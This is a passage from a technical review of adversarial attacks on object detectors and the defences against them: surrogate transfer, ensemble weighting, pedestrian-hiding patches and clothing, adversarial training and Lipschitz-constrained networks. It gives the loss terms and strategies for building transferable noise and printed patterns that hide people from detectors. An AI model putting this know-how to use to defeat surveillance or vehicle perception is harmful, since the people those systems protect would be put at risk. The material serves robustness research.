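The choice of surrogate made little difference on average. Faster R-CNN was the best, with a mean drop of 8.0% across the other six detectors, and DETR was the worst, with 6.4%. YOLOv3 with Darknet-53 came within a tenth of a point of Faster R-CNN. The drop varied more by target, from 4.4% to 11.1%.

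Random noise alone would cause much of this damage. The average attack did only about two points more damage than noise on DETR, and about one point more on GLIP.

EBAD was also a weak attack in this setup. Even with DETR's own weights, it removed just 8% of DETR's accuracy, less than noise from RetinaNet did, whereas AFOG had removed about 90% with a smaller budget. EBAD was designed to give one chosen object a chosen wrong label, which can leave many other detections in the image correct. A stronger attack might well show larger differences between surrogates.

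Attacks seem to transfer better when the surrogate and the target have similar backbones or detection heads. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet were each other's best surrogates, although Faster R-CNN has two stages and RetinaNet has one. They share a ResNet-50 backbone and prior boxes. The two YOLOv3 models were also each other's best surrogates, and they share a detection head but not a backbone.

A shared backbone did not guarantee transfer. Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, FCOS and DETR all had a ResNet-50, but noise generated on Faster R-CNN lowered performance by 19.1% on RetinaNet and by only 6.6% on FCOS and 7.4% on DETR. This is consistent with Nazeri and colleagues' tests, in which attacks weakened when transferred between DETR and Faster R-CNN.

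RetinaNet has prior boxes and FCOS doesn't, so the gap between them is one of the few results that could support a shared weakness in prior boxes. The results with FCOS as the surrogate support this less, because its noise reduced the performance of both Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet by about 10%, more than noise from most other surrogates did. The FCOS backbone may also have started from different pretrained weights, which would make it less similar to the other backbones than its name suggests.

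### Patches on pedestrians in 2026

Two attacks from 2026 that use printed patterns differed in how well they transferred between YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Patches from Huang and colleagues' AdvSerial transferred well between YOLO versions but seldom hid people from Faster R-CNN when the surrogate was a YOLO. TriPatch, the method in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, transferred strongly between the two designs.

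TriPatch places a patch on the body and combines three losses. One is the average confidence of the "person" boxes. The second multiplies each box's confidence by its overlap with the real person. The third concerns pairs of confident boxes:

$$L_{\text{nms}}=\operatorname{mean}_{(i,j)}\Big[\log\!\big(1+e^{\mathrm{IoU}(B_i,B_j)-\tau}\big)\,c_i c_j\Big].$$

$B_i$ is a box, $c_i$ is its confidence, and $\tau$ is the overlap threshold for non-maximum suppression, typically 0.5. The stated aim is to make the detector's boxes suppress one another.

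Minimising the formula instead reduces the overlap between boxes, so non-maximum suppression deletes fewer of them. Two boxes with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 and an IoU of 0.7 contribute 0.57 to the term. Reducing the IoU to 0.4 lowers this only to 0.46, while halving both confidences lowers it to 0.14. The term therefore acts mainly as another penalty on confidence, as the second term partly does. All three losses push down the scores of many overlapping boxes, much like Wu and colleagues' loss for invisibility patches. Those patches also transferred well from YOLO to Faster R-CNN in digital tests.

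AdvSerial has a harder task, because its pattern covers a whole garment and has to work from above. Huang and colleagues trained it on three kinds of images together: photographs with a flat patch pasted on, rendered people in random poses, and rendered sequences of a moving person. They also added a loss that rewards long unbroken runs of missed detections. High angles and folds in the cloth distort the pattern, which may remove details it needs to fool a second detector, so different results from the two methods don't show that either group made a mistake.

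The measure of success may matter too. In physical tests, AdvSerial lowered YOLOv5's average confidence from 84% to 39%, with a success rate of 75%. A success rate depends on the confidence threshold for counting a detection. Average precision also includes low-confidence boxes, so a person detected at 39% confidence can still count as a correct detection.

### What several surrogates add

An attacker who can't tell which surrogate is best can attack several at once, as Wu and colleagues did with their patches. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), who introduced EBAD in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, found that simply adding the surrogates' losses works badly. In their targeted attacks, YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so the noise fooled YOLOv3 but had little effect on Faster R-CNN.

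Their remedy is to multiply each loss $L_i$ by a weight

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N}L_j}{N\,L_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of surrogates. If Faster R-CNN's loss is 1 and YOLOv3's is 60, the weights are 30.5 and about 0.51, and each surrogate then contributes 30.5 to the total. Equal losses don't guarantee equal gradients, but the correction removes the worst of the imbalance.

EBAD then tunes the weights by querying the target. It computes an altered image, sends it to the target and stops if the attack succeeds. Otherwise it raises or lowers one weight, computes a new image and keeps the weight that gives the lowest loss on the target. This is not a pure transfer attack, because the attacker must see the target's boxes and scores to compute that loss.

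Cai and colleagues tested the method on 500 PASCAL VOC images, with perturbations limited to 10/255. The table gives the percentage of images in which the target detector assigned the attacker's chosen label to the chosen object.

| Surrogates | Weights | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox | FreeAnchor | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | | 31.3 | 31.2 | 29.8 | 40.4 | 10.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 | Equal | 11.6 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 5.6 |
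| Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 | Balanced | 30.9 | 33.4 | 27.2 | 36.0 | 12.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 | Balanced, tuned on target | 53.2 | 56.6 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 29.0 |
| Five detectors | Balanced, tuned on target | 68.9 | 70.2 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 53.2 |

Adding YOLOv3 with equal weights made the attack much worse than using Faster R-CNN alone. Balancing the weights only restored it to about the same level, with an average of 27.9% across the five targets, compared with 28.7% for Faster R-CNN alone. The second surrogate improved the attack only once the attacker began to query the target. Part of that gain may come from having up to five attempts per image, since one success is enough. Trying five random sets of weights would have shown how much the tuning adds.

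Going from two surrogates to five is better evidence that diversity helps, because both ensembles used the same number of queries. The average rose from 48.7% to 67.7%. DETR gained the most, although none of the three added surrogates (FCOS, Grid R-CNN and SSD) is a transformer.

Ensembles can also help without any queries. In Cai and colleagues' tests on segmentation networks, attacks made with a single surrogate left a PSPNet with ResNet-101 at 22 to 24 on the usual accuracy measure, and attacks made with an ensemble of two left it at 8.3. The losses of these networks are similar in size, so there was little imbalance between them to correct. However, the ensemble contained different networks from those used in the single-surrogate tests.

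Nguyen and colleagues' results also support the value of diversity. They tuned EBAD's weights on RetinaNet, then tested the images on other detectors. Using four surrogates instead of two increased the drop from 16.6 to 25.5% for DETR and from 15.1 to 23.3% for a ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN. Grounding DINO, a recent detector also trained on text, was more resistant. The drop for its Swin-T version rose from 5.8 to 9.1%, compared with 2.9% for random noise.

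The choice of surrogates matters as well as their number. When Nguyen and colleagues paired YOLOv3 with GLIP instead of Faster R-CNN, the drop for Grounding DINO grew from 5.8 to 8.0%, but the drop for DETR shrank from 16.6 to 12.5%. GLIP and this version of Grounding DINO both use a Swin-T backbone and were trained on text, while DETR shares a ResNet-50 backbone with Faster R-CNN.

Li and colleagues reported the largest gains from combining surrogates. With noise from a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN alone, GFL scored 34.2 and another detector, DetectoRS, scored 30.5. Adding noise from ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101 versions lowered these scores to 15.6 and 17.5. But the four targets in this test also had ResNet-101 or ResNeXt-101 backbones, so the added surrogates matched them more closely than the first one did. Summing several sets of noise can also make the total noise stronger, and Li and colleagues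 don't report how strong it was.

A fairer test in the same paper had mixed results. Combined noise from Faster R-CNN and TOOD left the unseen Deformable DETR at 8.9, compared with about 25 for noise from either alone. Combined noise from Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR left the unseen TOOD at 12.9, hardly lower than the 13.7 for Faster R-CNN alone, so a second surrogate that transfers poorly by itself apparently adds little.

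Noise from different surrogates can also be the starting point for an attack that queries the target, such as Liang and colleagues' GARSDC, which improves the noise by trial and error. When they started from both ResNet and VGG16 noise instead of ResNet noise alone, the attack on GFL needed an average of 1,838 queries per image, down from 3,037, and lowered GFL's mAP slightly more.

An attacker with only one good surrogate can vary that surrogate instead. T-SEA, the patch attack in the AugTrans comparison, randomly disturbs layers inside its single detector during training and blanks out random parts of the patch, so that the pattern doesn't depend on one exact network. Random resizing of the image, which provided most of the benefit of OSFD's transformations, has a similar purpose and takes much less computation than running five detectors.

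## Whether a hardened backbone or a hardened detection head blocks these attacks

Defence experiments can help separate the backbone's role from the head's, which is hard to do with transfer tests alone. A designer can harden one part of a detector and measure how much more resistant the whole detector becomes. Hardening the backbone provides most of the benefit against faint noise, but hardening the rest of the detector also makes a large difference against patterns printed on clothing.

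### Training on attacked images

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has already altered. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization searches for the noise $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the resulting image. Below, "hardened" describes a network trained this way.

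In a detector, $L$ is the sum of a class loss and a box loss. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, compared the gradients of the two losses and found that they differ in size and often disagree in direction. Suppose that raising a pixel's value by one unit raises the class loss by 4 and lowers the box loss by 6. An attack that raises the total loss would lower the pixel's value, which makes the object easier to classify. Zhang and Wang's method instead takes one step to raise each loss, producing two altered images, and trains on the one with the higher total loss.

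The detector was SSD with a VGG16 backbone, trained on PASCAL VOC with a perturbation budget of 8. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Training images | Clean | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | DAG | R-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Noise from the total loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Noise from the class loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
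| Noise from the box loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Stronger of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

The full method lowered SSD's clean accuracy by 24 points, or a third, but SSD kept most of the remaining accuracy under R-AP and more than half of it under DAG. Training against the box loss alone also raised accuracy under the class-loss attack from 1.5 to 23.7. This is consistent with a weakness in the backbone that the box and class outputs share, but doesn't prove it, because the class branch was trained on the same noisy images.

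In Zhang and Wang's tests, the hardened SSD also resisted noise transferred from SSD models with other backbones and from three other detector designs, including YOLO.

Separating the losses may matter less than these results suggest. Xiao Li, Chen and Hu (2023) retested older defences in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, using 20 attack steps, each a quarter of the budget. Under the class-loss attack, an SSD trained with Zhang and Wang's method scored 19.6, and one trained on noise from the total loss scored 20.7. AARD, a 2022 defence, scored 0.7 with these smaller steps, compared with the 41.5 originally reported under this kind of attack.

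### One hardened backbone under three heads

Detectors usually start from a backbone trained on ordinary photographs, and earlier defences hardened the detector only afterwards. Li, Chen and Hu instead started from a backbone already adversarially trained as an ImageNet classifier. They then trained the whole detector adversarially, using a learning rate ten times lower for the backbone to preserve its robustness.

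On PASCAL VOC with a budget of 8, this raised a hardened Faster R-CNN's accuracy under the class-loss attack from 19.0 to 32.2. Clean accuracy also rose, from 58.5 to 69.7, compared with 80.4 for an ordinary Faster R-CNN. Hardening still lowered clean accuracy, but by about half as much as before.

A repeat of the experiment on COCO used three very different heads, including those of FCOS, which has no prior boxes, and DN-DETR, a detection transformer. Each table cell gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, first on clean images and then under a class-loss attack with a budget of 4.

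| Detector | Ordinary training | Hardened, from an ordinary ResNet-50 | Hardened, from a hardened ResNet-50 | Hardened, from a hardened ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

Changing the detection head while keeping the backbone changed the score under attack by at most 2.5 points. Starting from a hardened ResNet-50 instead of an ordinary one raised that score by 7 to 9 points, and switching to ConvNeXt-T added another 4 to 7. Part of the ConvNeXt-T gain comes from better pretraining, since an older recipe for hardening the same backbone gave scores 2 to 3 points lower.

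DN-DETR is an exception to this pattern. Under an attack on the box loss, it scored 43.8 with the hardened starting point and 43.6 without it, while the other two detectors gained 7 and 11 points.

The best evidence that a hardened backbone helps comes from a Faster R-CNN whose hardened backbone was kept frozen while the rest of the detector trained. It scored 30.0 under attack on PASCAL VOC, close to the full method's 32.2. When the backbone instead trained at the full learning rate with the same optimiser, the score fell to 21.2, barely above the 20.0 for a detector that started from an ordinary backbone. Training presumably overwrote the features that made the backbone resistant.

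Li, Chen and Hu did not run the matching test on a detector, which would harden a head on top of a frozen ordinary backbone. They ran a similar test on a ResNet-50 classifier, which they split into two halves with about the same number of parameters. Accuracy under attack was 38.6% when they hardened only the early half and 9.9% when they hardened only the late half. They attribute this to noise growing as it passes through the layers, so that the change is too large for the later layers to correct. If the same holds for detectors, hardening only the head would offer little protection, but this is an inference from a classifier.

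When altered images were passed between the hardened detectors, the noise transferred more easily from one head to another than from one backbone to another. For example, noise from the ResNet-50 versions of Faster R-CNN and DN-DETR did more damage to a ResNet-50 FCOS than noise from detectors with ConvNeXt-T did. Every surrogate and target in this test was hardened, so the result may not hold for ordinary detectors.

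Huang and colleagues instead blamed differences in heads and training objectives when AdvSerial transferred poorly from YOLO to Faster R-CNN, succeeding only 4 to 30% of the time. But the two detectors generally have different backbones too, so the test can't show whether the backbones or these other differences caused the weak transfer.

### Against patches and clothing, the head matters more

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to visible patterns. During training, it places a patch at random on an object, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It also adds faint noise to the whole image. All the hardened detectors in the table start from a hardened ResNet-50. The figures are AP for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with patterns optimised against each detector and added digitally.

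| Detector | Training | Patch | Clothing texture | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| | Faint noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | Faint noise only | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| | Faint noise only | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
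| | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

These are large gains, and Faster R-CNN lost less than a point of clean accuracy on the pedestrian photographs used for the patch test. But the protection from the same kind of hardened backbone varied greatly with the detection head. After training on faint noise, Faster R-CNN still detected many people in adversarial clothing, while DN-DETR detected almost none. With PBCAT, FCOS did far better than DN-DETR against the clothing texture and far worse against the camouflage, although both were trained with the same patch settings. The finding that the head hardly matters therefore seems to hold only against faint noise.

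PBCAT also worked well against transferred patches. Two existing attacks made patches on an ordinary Faster R-CNN and cut its AP to 31.7 and 54.4. Against the same patches, the Faster R-CNN trained with PBCAT had an AP of 90.9 and 86.3.

### Limiting how far noise can grow

A designer can also limit a network's sensitivity directly, without training on attacked images. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, rebuilt SSD from layers that cannot enlarge a change in their input. For a network $g$, the aim is a small constant $C$ in

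$$\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2 \le C\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2 .$$

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. Sixteen layers that can each double a change could therefore enlarge it up to 65,536 times. If every layer has a constant of 1, the chain cannot enlarge the change.

On PASCAL VOC, LipSSD scored 16.6 under a class-loss attack and 37.4 under TOG's vanishing attack, while an ordinary SSD scored 1.8 and 2.2. Without an attack, LipSSD was much less accurate, scoring 56.6 against the ordinary SSD's 78.7. The attack budget limited the total noise to an amount that, if spread evenly, would change each pixel value by only about 1.5 on the 0 to 255 scale.

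Lébé and colleagues constrained the backbone and the class head but left the box head unconstrained. mAP under an attack on the box loss still rose from 2.6 to 33.2, a bigger gain than under an attack on the class loss. An ordinary box head can evidently do much better when it receives stable features, although mAP also depends on the class scores, which the constrained class head protects.

The same design worked on FCOS. On KITTI's driving scenes, it raised accuracy from 35.1 to 69.0 under a very faint class-loss attack and lowered clean accuracy from 78.7 to 74.7. Lébé and colleagues left out detection transformers because nobody has a good way to constrain self-attention. They also tested only attackers with full access to the model, so their results don't show how LipSSD would handle transferred noise.

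A looser version of LipSSD combined with Zhang and Wang's training did slightly worse than a hardened SSD against the two attacks used in training, but better against all four others, by up to 15 points. Some of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training also appears avoidable. A hardened SSD with batch normalisation, as in Zhang and Wang's original, scored 46.6 on clean images, while a version without it scored 64.1.

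### Hardened models can be better surrogates

Hardening a network helps it resist attacks, but can make noise computed on it more damaging to other networks. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested this on image classifiers, not detectors. They hardened 36 architectures. They then used small versions of four designs as surrogates and eight larger networks as targets, each in an ordinary and a hardened version. The surrogates included convolutional networks and a transformer. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, in percent, on 2,000 ImageNet images under a momentum attack with a budget of 16.

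| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Hardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Hardened | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Hardening the surrogate lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by a further 6 points and that of hardened targets by a further 35. It strengthened the attack in all 32 pairings with hardened targets and in 27 of the 32 with ordinary ones. Most of the exceptions were pairs of closely related networks. For example, noise from an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary EfficientNet-B7 to 14.4%, while noise from a hardened B0 reduced it only to 22.9%. An attacker who knows the target's architecture may therefore do better with an ordinary surrogate of similar architecture, provided the target isn't hardened.

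Awad and colleagues suggest that hardened networks rely on more general features. In their example, a heat map for a hardened network highlights an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the map for an ordinary network highlights feathers and patches of background. If they are right, noise that damages the general features would harm many networks. A few heat maps are weak evidence for this explanation, but the transfer results don't depend on it.

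The size of the effect may depend on the noise budgets. The networks were trained against noise of at most 2, while the attack used 16. A direct attack with a budget of 5 cut a hardened DenseNet121's accuracy to 8%, so none of these targets was likely to resist a well-aimed attack with a budget of 16. The gap between the two kinds of surrogate could be much smaller against targets hardened at a budget closer to the attack's.

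The PBCAT experiments are weak evidence that something similar happens with detectors. The hardened Faster R-CNN scored 80.7 and 83.1 against patches made on hardened versions of FCOS and DN-DETR, somewhat lower than against patches made on an ordinary Faster R-CNN. But the patches came from different attack methods, which could explain the gap.

Hardened ResNet-50 backbones are free to download, so an attacker can build a surrogate from the same weights the defender started with. Tests of a hardened detector should therefore include noise made with hardened surrogates as well as noise made with an ordinary one, such as that in the AOCO test set.

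### What a designer can change or hide

Removing the prior boxes or the RPN does not protect a detector from an attacker who has its weights. After ordinary training, FCOS and DN-DETR were almost as inaccurate under the class-loss attack as Faster R-CNN. If the attacker lacks the weights, using a different head from the model the noise was made on may help somewhat, as it did when noise made on DETR was used against Faster R-CNN. But AugTrans and OSFD nearly disabled DETR with noise made on a Faster R-CNN, so a designer can't rely on this protection.

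Changing the type of attention a detector uses can weaken an attack designed for the old type, as it did with Deformable DETR. This protection is narrow, since the noise in *Corrupting Attention* transferred in both directions between DETR and DINO, although both used the same type of backbone.

Hiding the prior-box or RPN settings probably helps even less, since an attack such as TransRPN uses only the backbone's feature maps. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared an attacker who knows the target's box settings with one who doesn't.

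By the same reasoning, an unfamiliar backbone should protect a detector better than an unfamiliar head. *AdROD* (2026) describes such a defence for YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The defence uses random noise to generate many versions of a detector, each with different weights in the backbone and in the neck, the layers that connect the backbone to the head. An attacker who knows the design may still not know which weights are in use. However, the versions all derive from one base detector, so adversarial noise that damages their shared features could still transfer.
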